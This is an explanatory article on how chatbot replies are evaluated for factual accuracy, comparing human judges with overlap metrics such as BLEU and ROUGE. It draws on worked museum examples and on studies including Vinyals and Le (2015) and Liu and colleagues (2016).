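# Human evaluation of factual accuracy in chatbot responses, compared with automatic overlap metrics

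## What human judges and overlap scores measure

In human evaluation of a chatbot, people read its replies and judge them, for instance on whether they are true and whether they answer the question. A cheaper method is to use an overlap metric, which is a count of the words or word sequences that a reply shares with another text. This text, called the reference reply, is usually one that a person wrote to the same message. Overlap metrics came into chatbot research from machine translation and text summarization, where they had shown some agreement with human judgement. They agree with it much less when used on chatbot replies.

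Both methods remain common. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on natural language generation (NLG) from 2020 to 2025. About 95% of them used automatic metrics, and BLEU, an overlap metric from 2002, was still the most common one in papers on dialogue. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the period. By 2025, 46% of papers used an AI judge, a language model that researchers prompt to grade another model's reply. Only 16% of that year's papers checked the AI judge against people.

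Suppose a visitor asks a museum's chatbot, "What time does the museum open on Sunday?" The chatbot has a short notice to work from. This notice is its knowledge source, the document that holds the facts a reply should rest on. It gives the Sunday opening time as nine in the morning and adds that the museum is free on Monday. A member of staff has written the reference reply, "the museum opens at nine on sunday", in lower case because programs usually strip capitals and punctuation before they count. Three chatbots answer:

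- "the museum opens at ten on sunday", which is false;
- "the museum is free on monday", which is true but off topic;
- "doors open from 9 am", which is correct.

### Counting shared words

The simplest overlap metric is F1. It combines precision P, the share of the reply's words that also occur in the reference reply, with recall R, the share of the reference reply's words that also occur in the reply. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

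F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The visitor would rank the three replies in the opposite order from their F1 scores. In the false reply, every word except "ten" matches the reference reply. Both have seven words, so P and R are both 6/7 and F1 is 0.86. The Monday reply shares "the", "museum" and "on" with the reference, which gives P = 3/6, R = 3/7 and an F1 of 0.46. The correct reply shares no words with the reference, so its F1 is 0. "Open" and "opens" count as different strings, as do "9" and "nine".

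Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM built BLEU to score machine translations against translations by people. It extends the count to n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words. For each length n the program computes a precision:

pₙ = (n-grams of the reply that also occur in the reference reply) / (all n-grams of the reply)

A repeated n-gram earns credit only as often as it occurs in the reference reply. BLEU-N is then the geometric mean of the precisions for lengths 1 to N, multiplied by a brevity penalty BP:

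BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the length of the reply and r is the length of the reference reply. The brevity penalty lowers the BLEU-2 score of the two-word reply "the museum" to 0.08, from what would otherwise be a perfect score.

For the false reply, p₁ is 6/7 as before. Four of the reply's six two-word sequences match ("the museum", "museum opens", "opens at" and "on sunday") and two do not ("at ten" and "ten on"), so p₂ is 4/6. The two texts are equally long, so BP is 1. BLEU-2 is therefore the square root of 6/7 × 4/6, or 0.76. The one wrong word makes the reply useless to the visitor but lowers the score by about a quarter.

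Most researchers set N to 4, which is harsher. The false reply still gets 0.49, but the Monday reply drops from a BLEU-2 of 0.27 to a BLEU-4 of 0, because no three-word sequence matches and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, note that modern versions add a small smoothing constant to avoid this. They also note that BLEU's designers meant it for whole collections of text, with several reference translations per sentence. Scoring a single short reply against a single reference reply is very different from that intended use.

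Chin-Yew Lin built ROUGE, a family of scores, to compare automatic summaries with summaries by people. The version that matters most for chatbots is ROUGE-L. It rests on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

P = LCS / c, R = LCS / r, ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

ROUGE-L equals F1 for the three museum replies because the shared words come in the same order. "On sunday the museum opens at nine" has the same words as the reference reply in a different order, so its F1 is 1. Its longest common subsequence with the reference is five words ("the museum opens at nine"), so its ROUGE-L is 0.71.

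| Reply | True | Supported by the notice | Addresses the question | F1 | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the museum opens at ten on sunday" | no | no | yes | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| "the museum is free on monday" | yes | yes | no | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| "doors open from 9 am" | yes | yes | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Good translations of the same sentence tend to share many words because they have to carry the same content, but good replies to the same message can differ even in meaning. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one speaker suggests seeing a film. The reference reply declines in favour of something active, while the model's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but the model's has a BLEU score of 0. More reference replies would help, though Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop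 on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, consider it infeasible to collect enough to cover the reasonable answers.

The museum replies were invented to show this inversion, but Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, found a similar one in about 12,000 replies from real dialogue systems. They measured each reply's overlap with the knowledge source instead of the reference reply (the idea behind a score called Knowledge F1) and compared the results with human labels. Overall, replies that the source supported had higher median scores than unsupported ones, so overlap gives some indication of whether a reply is supported. However, unsupported replies that copied long stretches of the source scored higher on average than supported replies that paraphrased it.

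### Accuracy, groundedness and appropriateness

The table has three columns of human verdicts because a reply can fail in three separate ways. Factual accuracy means that what the reply says is true. Groundedness means that a given knowledge source supports the reply, even if the reply is false. Appropriateness means that the reply fits the conversation and addresses what the user asked.

A reply can be appropriate, grounded or accurate without being either of the other two. The false museum reply is appropriate because it gives the visitor an opening time for Sunday, as requested, but the time is wrong and contradicts the notice. If the notice were out of date and the museum now charged on Mondays, the reply "The museum is free on monday" would be grounded in the notice but false and off topic. The reply "the rhine flows into the north sea" is accurate, but it has no basis in the notice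 and is irrelevant to the visitor's question.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues turned groundedness into a test that people can apply. Given a source P and a statement s, the judge asks whether it would be right to say "According to P, s". A preliminary stage removes replies too unclear to interpret. The judge then fills in what the conversation leaves unsaid, so "Doors open from 9 am" becomes "the museum's doors open from 9 am on Sunday". Only this fuller sentence is tested, and it passes. Rashkin and colleagues do not try to judge whether the statement is true, because they think that would also require assessing the quality of the source.

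Groundedness without appropriateness is also a practical problem, because a chatbot can avoid unsupported claims by saying very little. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, a Google test in which models answer requests about a document. A user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document fully supports this reply, but the reply doesn't explain why revenue fell. The test therefore disqualifies such replies and counts them as inaccurate, even if they are well grounded.

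*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), the successor to that test, gives two separate verdicts on replies to questions about images. One is whether the reply includes the essential facts from a list that people drew up, and the other is whether it contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts more often than OpenAI's GPT-5 (67.7% of cases against 59.9%), but GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often (64.7% against 58.8%). A single average would hide this difference, which matters to anyone choosing between the models for a use where one kind of failure would do more harm than the other.

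Everyone uses "hallucination" for content that a model has in some sense made up, but some researchers mean content that is false and others mean content that the source does not support. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which a document puts Google's founding year at 2001 and the model answers 1998. The answer is correct but still a hallucination relative to the document. Dziri and colleagues would label it the same way, since their category of unsupported replies does not consider truth. *HalluLens* (2025) adds another criterion, consistency with the model's training data, and criticizes earlier schemes for conflating hallucination with factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) sides with researchers who reserve "hallucination" for a mismatch with the evidence the model was supposed to use, and who leave truth to an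 outside check. Two published hallucination rates may therefore count quite different things.

### What the judges do

Human judges are usually either crowd workers, whom researchers recruit online and pay by the task, or experts in the subject or in the rating method. Mehri and colleagues, reporting on a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, write that trained experts tend to agree with one another more than crowd workers do but are harder to recruit. Crowd workers may also be more generous. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), they gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. The gap could be smaller or larger for factual accuracy. There would probably be hardly any gap on simple facts like opening hours, but a serious one on questions about drug doses.

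The information judges are given matters at least as much as who they are. Liu and colleagues gave their judges the conversation and one proposed reply. A judge who sees only these has no grounds for rejecting "the museum opens at ten on sunday", which is a sensible answer to the visitor. Dziri and colleagues also supplied the passage the chatbot was supposed to use, which lets a judge catch the error if the passage is right. To judge factual accuracy, people must already know the answer or look it up, which takes time and money.

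Human evaluations also differ in the form of answer they ask for. On the scale in Liu and colleagues, 1 means that a reply is not appropriate or sensible and 5 that it is very reasonable. Such scales record degrees, but two people can score the same reply differently because they use the scale differently. Yes/no labels avoid that problem but require a decision about how to label replies that are only partly accurate. Under the rule in Jacovi and colleagues, one unsupported claim makes a whole long reply "not accurate". Dziri and colleagues used three labels, for replies that the source fully supports, replies with any unsupported information, and generic remarks such as "I don't know about that". Three people labelled each reply, and the majority decided. People can also compare replies with one another, which produced better agreement than rating scales in research that Mehri and colleagues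 cite.

According to Mehri and colleagues, human ratings of the same utterance often differ significantly, the wording of the question affects the results, and one person's scores can vary with mood. Research teams also use different names for similar qualities. What one team calls relevance (being on topic with the immediate conversation) is close to what another calls appropriateness. Readers could resolve these differences if papers described their procedures, but many do not. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent papers that used human evaluation of longer texts, and only around half included the guidelines for the judges or gave a reason for the qualities they chose to measure.

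In a case study, a researcher reads a few replies closely and publishes them with comments, without a panel or scores. This can establish that a kind of error occurs, but hardly how often. An AI judge can grade thousands of replies using written instructions much like those given to people, but researchers need human labels to check whether its grades are reliable.

### Agreement between judges

If two judges disagree about half the replies, their average says little about the replies. The obvious check is the share of replies to which both give the same label, but two people who label at random will also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

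κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

When two judges label 100 replies as true or false and agree on 80, their kappa depends on how many replies each judge calls true. If each calls 50 true and 50 false, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If each calls 90 true and 10 false, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to −0.11. The low figure is fair because, with these totals, the judges must have agreed on 80 true replies but on no false ones, and an accuracy check is meant to find the false ones.

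When a chatbot is mostly right, "false" is the rare label, and raters can agree often but still have low chance-corrected agreement. *Frankentext* (2025), a study of stories that a language model assembles from scraps of human writing, found that raw agreement between 0.67 and 0.97 could occur with low chance-corrected values. The number of labels also matters. When Mei and colleagues tested their own readers, yes/no questions produced 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51, while questions with several options produced 69% agreement and a kappa of 0.52, because people are less likely to pick the same answer by chance when there are more options.

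For rating scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, can handle more than two judges. Dziri and colleagues report an alpha of 0.7 for their labels, after two training rounds with individual feedback. High agreement shows that the judges apply the labels consistently, but they can still be wrong. For example, two people who have never seen the museum's notice may both accept ten o'clock as the right answer.

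### Comparing a metric with people

To find out whether an overlap metric can stand in for human judges, researchers score the same replies both ways and compute a correlation. Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line. For metric scores x and human scores y, with means x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Pearson correlation runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to +1. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, where the lowest score is ranked 1, the next 2 and so on. It measures only how closely the metric's ordering of replies matches people's, so a metric that always rises with human ratings, but by uneven amounts, can have a perfect Spearman correlation and a lower Pearson correlation.

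Suppose judges who have the museum's notice rate the replies for overall usefulness, giving the false reply 1, the Monday reply 2 and the correct reply 5. The F1 scores are 0.86, 0.46 and 0, respectively. The order is exactly reversed, so the Spearman correlation is −1. The Pearson correlation is −0.97 because the points lie close to a falling line but not quite on it. These three replies were hand-picked, so the result doesn't show how F1 behaves in general.

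*A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) explains that many systems' scores differ by tiny amounts, and that Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, harshly penalizes a metric for swapping two such systems. For that reason, the organizers of WMT, a yearly machine translation competition, switched to Pearson correlation in 2014 for comparing whole systems.

The correlation between human ratings and overlap scores also depends on whether each data point is a single reply (response level) or a chatbot's average over all its replies (system level). Suppose people rate one chatbot's two replies 5 and 3, and another's 3 and 1, while F1 gives the first chatbot's replies 0.4 and 0.8 and the second's 0.1 and 0.5. The first chatbot has the higher average on both measures, 4 to 2 in human ratings and 0.6 to 0.3 in F1. But within each chatbot, the reply that people rated lower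 has the higher F1 score, and the Pearson correlation over the four replies is −0.14.

Averaging a metric's scores over many replies lets errors on single replies cancel out, so a metric can be good enough to choose between two versions of a chatbot but useless for catching a false answer before it reaches a user. System-level correlations with human ratings also call for caution, because a study may compare only a few systems, and so few points can correlate by chance.

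Mehri and colleagues question the procedure itself, because a low correlation may mean either that the metric is bad or that the metric and the judges measured different qualities. In the museum example, judges who never see the notice and rate only appropriateness will probably give the false reply a 5, the Monday reply a 1 and the correct reply a 5. The Pearson correlation with F1 then moves from −0.97 to −0.04, although the replies and their F1 scores have not changed.

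## Arguing from sample conversations: a neural chatbot of 2015

In 2015, building a chatbot usually meant writing rules by hand for one narrow subject, such as booking airline tickets. Vinyals and Le, at Google, instead trained a neural network to predict the next line of a conversation from the lines before it (*A Neural Conversational Model*, 2015). They trained one version on the chat logs of an IT helpdesk and the other on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. The subtitles don't indicate who is speaking, so Vinyals and Le treated every line as a reply to the one before.

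The paper reports an automatic score called perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. The subtitle model scored 17, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 17 equally likely words, while a simpler model that looks only at the last few words scored 28. But a model can be good at predicting film dialogue and still give false answers, and most of the paper's information about the answers comes from the conversations it reproduces.

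### The printed conversations

In one helpdesk conversation, a user can't connect to the company network. The chatbot asks about the operating system and the error message, then sends the user to a web page. The user reports that the connection now works, and Vinyals and Le confirm that the page deals with network access. In another conversation, a user with a crashing browser says that the computer runs Linux, but the chatbot later asks, "is it windows xp or windows 7?"

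The subtitle model answered ten of sixteen general knowledge questions correctly, if "he is a hero" counts as a correct answer about Skywalker. It correctly answered that the sky is blue, that a cat has four legs and cannot fly, and that two plus two is four. It wrongly answered that a spider has three legs and a centipede eight, that Bill Clinton is a billionaire, and that ten minus two is seventy-two. It gave the color of water as "water" and the color of blood as "the same as a black eye."

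Vinyals and Le found it encouraging that the model could "remember facts, understand contexts, perform common sense reasoning" without the usual hand-built parts. They add that most of the questions do not occur in the training data, so the model was not just looking up stored answers. They admit that its answers are short and sometimes unsatisfying, but they worried more about its inconsistency. The model answered that it was a lawyer when they asked "what is your job?" and a doctor when they asked "what do you do?"

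These conclusions are mostly modest, and the examples support them. In the introduction, Vinyals and Le go further and credit the approach with "fluent and accurate replies". "Fluent" is fair, but the model answered six of sixteen very easy questions badly, which is too many to call its replies accurate. Vinyals and Le do not comment on the spider or the subtraction.

### Two hundred questions against CleverBot

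Vinyals and Le also compared the model with CleverBot, a popular chatbot that they describe as rule-based. They picked 200 questions, collected an answer to each from both bots, and had four judges recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compare every pair. Each judge chose the bot they preferred or declared a tie. A result counted when at least three of the four agreed.

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
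| Judges preferred the neural model | 97 |
| Judges preferred CleverBot | 60 |
| Tie | 20 |
| Fewer than three judges agreed | 23 |

The neural model won 62% of the 157 questions that had a winner. If each bot had been equally likely to win each question, a gap this wide would come up less than 1% of the time, so the judges did prefer the neural model on these questions. It is harder to say whether they would prefer it on others, because Vinyals and Le do not explain how they picked the 200 questions in the test.

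More importantly, the judges were not asked about factual accuracy. A preference mixes accuracy with appropriateness, style and humor, and each judge can weigh these differently. In one published example where the judges disagreed, the question was "What's thirty plus forty?" The neural model replied "Sixty?" and CleverBot replied "What should we talk about?" A judge who cares about staying on topic will choose the neural model's answer, while one who cares about accuracy may call a tie because neither answer is correct.

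CleverBot did worse mostly because it ignored the question. Asked how many legs a cat has, it answered "An ant." But it gave a centipede between thirty and two hundred legs, which was far closer than the neural model's answer. The 97 wins therefore don't measure how many of the neural model's answers were true, since it could have won many of them with false answers that at least addressed the question. Vinyals and Le put all 200 questions and both sets of answers online, so a reader could count the true ones. They also wrote that designing a good, quick measure of a chatbot's quality was still an open problem.

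### What a single example can establish

The model calls itself both a lawyer and a doctor, which proves that it can contradict itself. One honestly reported example is enough to prove this, however the researchers found it. The example also shows what the error looks like. Neither answer is odd in itself, so judges who rate one reply at a time would accept both, and so would most automatic metrics. Only someone who reads the two answers together would notice the problem. Examples can also expose a metric's faults, as when Liu and colleagues showed that BLEU gave a score of 0 to a sensible reply about a film.

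An example can also suggest a cause, but it rarely confirms one. Vinyals and Le blame the contradiction on the simplicity of their model and data. This is plausible, since the subtitles mix the lines of many characters, presumably including both lawyers and doctors. But it remains a guess without a test, such as retraining the model with the speakers labelled and asking the two questions again.

Van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021), in *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, make this point about generated text in general. If an automatic match report credits a player with one goal instead of three, the program may have made a mistake or faithfully copied a mistake in its data, and the text is the same either way. Sometimes the kind of error is also unclear. If the report gives player A two points when A scored one and B scored two, either the number or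 the name could be wrong.

### Why examples give no error rate

A chatbot that is wrong 60% of the time could still fill a page with sixteen correct answers if its makers asked it about 40 questions and left out the failures. If they drew sixteen replies at random, the chance that all of them were correct would be 0.4^16, or less than one in two million. A page of correct answers is therefore very strong evidence against a 60% error rate if the makers drew the replies at random, but no evidence against it if they chose them for being correct.

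This can happen even when researchers are honest. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a paper about a public collection of data sets for testing classification programs, demonstrates how a worthless idea can look very good on twenty hand-picked data sets. It also notes that many papers report on only part of the collection without explaining why, and that an outsider has essentially no way to know whether the choice was fair.

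Vinyals and Le included failures in their samples, such as the answers about the spider and the subtraction. But they don't state how they chose the sixteen questions, so the six bad answers can't be used to estimate the model's error rate. Even if the questions had been chosen at random, the estimate would be imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 65%.

A clean sample also proves less than people tend to expect. If the true error rate is p, the chance of drawing n replies without an error is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

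(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For twenty replies this gives 13.9%, so someone who finds no errors in twenty random replies can only say, with 95% confidence, that the chatbot errs less than about 14% of the time.

| Random replies, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 170 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The table includes a row for 170 because Mei and colleagues found that this was the median sample size in recent human evaluations of longer texts, among papers that reported one. A sample that size is enough to tell a fairly reliable chatbot from a bad one. It is far too small for the case that worries Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, of a medical system that gives good output 99.9% of the time and harmful output the other 0.1%. Ruling out a harm rate that high would take about 3,000 random replies,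 none of them harmful. All these figures also assume that the reader notices every error.

### A reader who knows the facts

Most false statements are harder to catch than the claim that a spider has three legs. Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) open *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* with a much more convincing example. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, about Kyunghyun Cho, a machine learning researcher at New York University. They sent the answer to Cho, who identified the false statements, and they highlighted those in the published figure.

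The reply calls Cho a former Go champion from Korea who now works at Google/DeepMind. It also lists conferences that Cho supposedly helped to run, techniques to which Cho supposedly contributed, and three prizes, each with a year. The conferences are real, and the sentences read like an ordinary academic biography. Cho could check these claims from memory, but a crowd worker would have to search old conference programs and lists of prizewinners, and failing to find Cho's name there would not fully disprove them.

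Shuster and colleagues use "hallucination" here to mean a plausible but factually incorrect statement, whether or not a given source supports it. The subject of the biography is probably the best judge of whether its statements are true.

Cho can judge only a biography of Cho, so researchers who wanted to check a thousand biographies this way would need the help of a thousand subjects. The figure also shows only one reply, chosen to illustrate a problem, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-3 did worse with little-known people than with famous ones.

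### How rarely papers describe errors

Vinyals and Le did at least show their model's mistakes. Van Miltenburg and colleagues planned to compile an overview of the errors that text-generating systems make, using papers from the field's specialist conferences, but too few papers described any. They instead counted how many papers included an error analysis, in which people went through a set of outputs systematically, sorted the errors into categories and reported the numbers. The table covers papers that presented a text-generating system.

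| Conference year | Suitable papers | Mention any errors | Contain an error analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| 2015 | 20 | 4 | 1 (5%) |
| 2020 | 35 | 19 | 4 (11%) |

Most of the mentions were general or superficial. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) remark in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* that this leaves it unclear what kinds of errors current systems make, and how many. They cite a study of automatic summaries of medical trials as an example of what a proper analysis can find. About half the summaries failed to report the effect of the treatment correctly, which a general rating of quality could easily have hidden.

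Gehrmann and colleagues reported that about 23% of papers had an error analysis in 2021, but they included larger conferences, so the two figures do not show a trend.

Van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues surveyed people in the field to find out why researchers skip error analysis, and received 72 responses (*Barriers and enabling factors for error analysis in NLG research*). Those who had done an error analysis named a lack of resources, chiefly time, as the main difficulty, but 22 of 23 would consider doing one again. One respondent considered error analysis unnecessary for academic publishing but standard procedure in industry. People who care about the subject were probably more likely to answer, so the field as a whole may be less enthusiastic.

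The evidence on whether practice has since improved is mixed. Since late 2022, major conferences on language processing have required every paper to include a section on its limitations. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 16,067 such sections from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 10% of papers had one before the rule, and practically all do now. But authors mostly admit that their study was narrow, for instance that they tested only a few models or languages. Over 65% of the sections included such an admission in 2025, up from about 30% in 2020. Admissions that the system performed badly at something were much rarer, appearing in 7.5% of long papers and 12.2% of short ones at one of the conferences. This count would miss any errors that authors discuss elsewhere in a paper.

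Reiter, who has worked in the field since 1990, sees more studies in which knowledgeable people mark specific problems in a text, though evaluation remains "almost always quantitative". In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give test designers a checklist that includes both a qualitative and a quantitative analysis of common failures. Although this advice has spread, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, still describe manual error analysis as "often skipped in practice" and propose using a language model to do it.

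Their program explains what went wrong in each failed output and groups the explanations into types. On 297 failures that people had already analyzed, the best models identified the same problem as the people did about two thirds of the time. That could save a developer many hours. But the program only analyzes outputs that another metric has already scored low, so it would never examine a fluent falsehood that the metric missed. The researchers also left out failures with several problems at once, which are presumably harder to explain.

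### Rules for a sound case study

Much of what van Miltenburg and colleagues recommended in 2021 is practical even for a small case study. Researchers should draw replies at random to get the least biased picture. They can find errors faster by picking difficult questions or low-rated replies, but they should then explain how they chose them so that nobody mistakes the result for a typical sample. In either case, they should leave out replies they examined while building the system, because they have probably already fixed the errors in them.

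Ideally, at least two people who did not build the system should then mark the errors, without knowing which system wrote which reply. They need written definitions of each error category, with borderline examples. The paper should report how often each category occurred and how well the markers agreed, and the authors should release all the replies and labels. For factual accuracy, the markers must also know the subject or have time to look things up.

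Vinyals and Le could have followed the most important of these rules with almost no extra work by writing down their general knowledge questions in advance, printing every answer and marking the false ones. They would also have needed to say how many times they asked each question. They note that CleverBot's answers vary between attempts, and with such a chatbot it is easy to keep asking until a good reply appears. Asking every question a fixed number of times removes that temptation, and fact-checkers have since repeated questions to chatbots in a similar way.

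The contradiction about the model's job could also have led to a measurement. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that researchers who find an error build a new test around it. Here, the test might contain two differently worded questions about each of 50 facts, such as the chatbot's job, age and home town. If 10 of the 50 pairs produced contradictory answers, the estimated contradiction rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 34%.

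## Overlap scores against human ratings of Twitter and Ubuntu replies, 2016

In 2015, Vinyals and Le called for a good, quick measure of a chatbot's quality. Other researchers were already using BLEU as one. A year later, Liu and colleagues tested whether BLEU and similar scores agree with human ratings of chatbot replies. They found weak agreement on small talk from Twitter and none on Ubuntu technical help. A later correction to their data removed most of the agreement on Twitter.

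### Twenty conversations, five replies each

Liu and colleagues used 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, chat logs in which people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. They collected five replies to each conversation: two existing messages, each picked by a different program, one new message composed by a neural network, one written by a person, and one random line from elsewhere in the data. The replies therefore ranged from nonsense to very good, so a working metric had plenty of differences to detect.

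Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the appropriateness of 100 replies per dataset on a scale from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues excluded two volunteers who agreed too little with the others. Agreement among the remaining 23 was only moderate, with a median kappa of about 0.55, but their average ratings were much more stable because individual differences largely cancel out in an average. When Liu and colleagues split the judges into two random groups, the groups' average ratings had a Spearman correlation of about 0.95. Noise in the ratings therefore probably explains little of any mismatch between them and a metric's scores.

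Each metric compared a reply with a single reference reply, the message that came next in the original conversation. Liu and colleagues tested BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, an overlap metric that also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word. They also tested three embedding metrics, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings, and an asterisk marks those statistically significant at the 5% level.

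| Compared with the human ratings | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36* | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34* | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Highest of the embedding metrics | 0.23* | 0.09 |
| One half of the judges against the other | 0.95* | 0.96* |

With 100 replies, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be significant, so the Ubuntu results rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.08 to 0.31 for BLEU-4 on Ubuntu and 0.17 to 0.52 for BLEU-2 on Twitter. These intervals are probably too narrow, because five replies to the same conversation are not fully independent.

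Liu and colleagues suspect that the metrics did worse on Ubuntu because a correct reply there contains specific technical words, which the chatbots rarely produced. Technical conversations may also allow a wider range of good replies.

### Why good replies score near zero

As with the suggestion to see a film, most messages have many good replies, but the metric sees only one of them. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, call this the one-to-many problem. A good reply may therefore share few words with the reference reply, and longer word sequences match even less often. In the data of Liu and colleagues, only four replies had a BLEU-4 score above one billionth. BLEU-4 could still correlate with the ratings at 0.34 because of the smoothing constant. Suppose a reply has no matching sequences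 of three or four words, and the program puts the constant ε in place of both p₃ and p₄. Then

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × ε × ε)^(1/4) = BP × √ε × (p₁ × p₂)^(1/4)

√ε is the same for every such reply, so scores differ only because of matching single words, matching word pairs and the brevity penalty, as in BLEU-2. Liu and colleagues describe BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 as scaled, noisy versions of BLEU-2.

They also found that BLEU scores depend on things that people hardly notice. When they removed punctuation and stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "to"), BLEU-2's Spearman correlation with human ratings on Twitter fell from 0.36 to 0.20, so much of the agreement had come from punctuation and words that carry little meaning. BLEU also varied with length. Replies within about six words of the reference reply's length had an average BLEU-1 of 0.17, against 0.10 for the rest, while people rated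 the two groups almost the same (2.66 and 2.57).

### Two replies on which people and metrics disagree

Liu and colleagues also published two examples from Twitter. In one, someone asks how many people a venue called Panaad can hold, and another user gives the figure. In the reference reply, the first person is glad to know the capacity, thanks the other user and wishes them a great evening. The proposed reply is "makes sense. thanks!" People rated it highly because it serves the same purpose, but the metrics scored it low because the wording is so different.

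In the other conversation, someone who has never felt so sad asks whether a friend really wants to hear the long story. In the reference reply, the friend says they have all day to listen. People gave the proposed reply, "i know, i 'm just so happy for you!!!!!!!", a low rating, but it got high scores from the embedding metrics. Liu and colleagues attribute the high scores to the frequent word "i" and the closeness of "happy" to "welcome", which occurs in the reference reply.

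The correlations show that the metrics and the judges often disagree, and the two examples show how. A metric can give a good reply a low score or a hurtful reply a high one. BLEU-2 scored both replies near zero, so it did not distinguish the good one from the bad one. Two chosen examples don't show how common each error is, but the evidence of frequent disagreement comes from the correlations, which cover all 100 replies.

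### A leftover marker in the data

The Twitter result turned out to depend on a mistake in preparing the text. Every message began with a marker for the first, second or third speaker, left over from the neural network's input format, and the metrics counted this marker as a word. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, a team that included most of the original researchers, removed the markers and repeated the calculation. They also collected ratings from crowd workers for 4,104 new Twitter replies. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

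| Metric | Original data | Markers removed | New replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.06 |

After the correction, none of the recalculated overlap metrics correlated significantly with the ratings. Lowe and colleagues conclude that the metrics had relied heavily on the markers to find matching word pairs. It is less clear why this made BLEU's scores correlate with the ratings. The markers may have raised the scores of short replies more, since a marker is one of five items in a four-word reply but one of twenty in a nineteen-word reply, and Lowe and colleagues note that people tend to prefer short replies.

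The correction strengthens the 2016 paper's main conclusion but undermines some of its details. Liu and colleagues recommended BLEU-2 over BLEU-4, but the corrected figures don't support this. The results on stopwords and length might also have been different without the markers.

Each reply in the larger experiment received only one rating, which is noisier than an average of 23, but noise can't explain correlations this close to zero. Lowe and colleagues trained a neural network called ADEM to predict the ratings, and it reached a Spearman correlation of 0.43 on replies held back from training, so the ratings were partly predictable, though not from shared words. Of 237 replies that people rated 4 or 5, 147 got the equivalent of 2 or less from both BLEU-2 and ROUGE.

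### Reasonable replies can be false

These judges rated appropriateness and did not check facts, so a reply that gave the wrong capacity for Panaad could easily have earned a high rating. A volunteer with a computer science background might have recognized a bad command in an Ubuntu reply, but nobody was required to test it.

Lowe and colleagues' ratings have the same limit. In a preliminary survey, they asked crowd workers to rate separately how good a reply was overall and how well it stayed on topic. The two scores correlated at 0.72, so the workers were apparently judging much the same thing both times.

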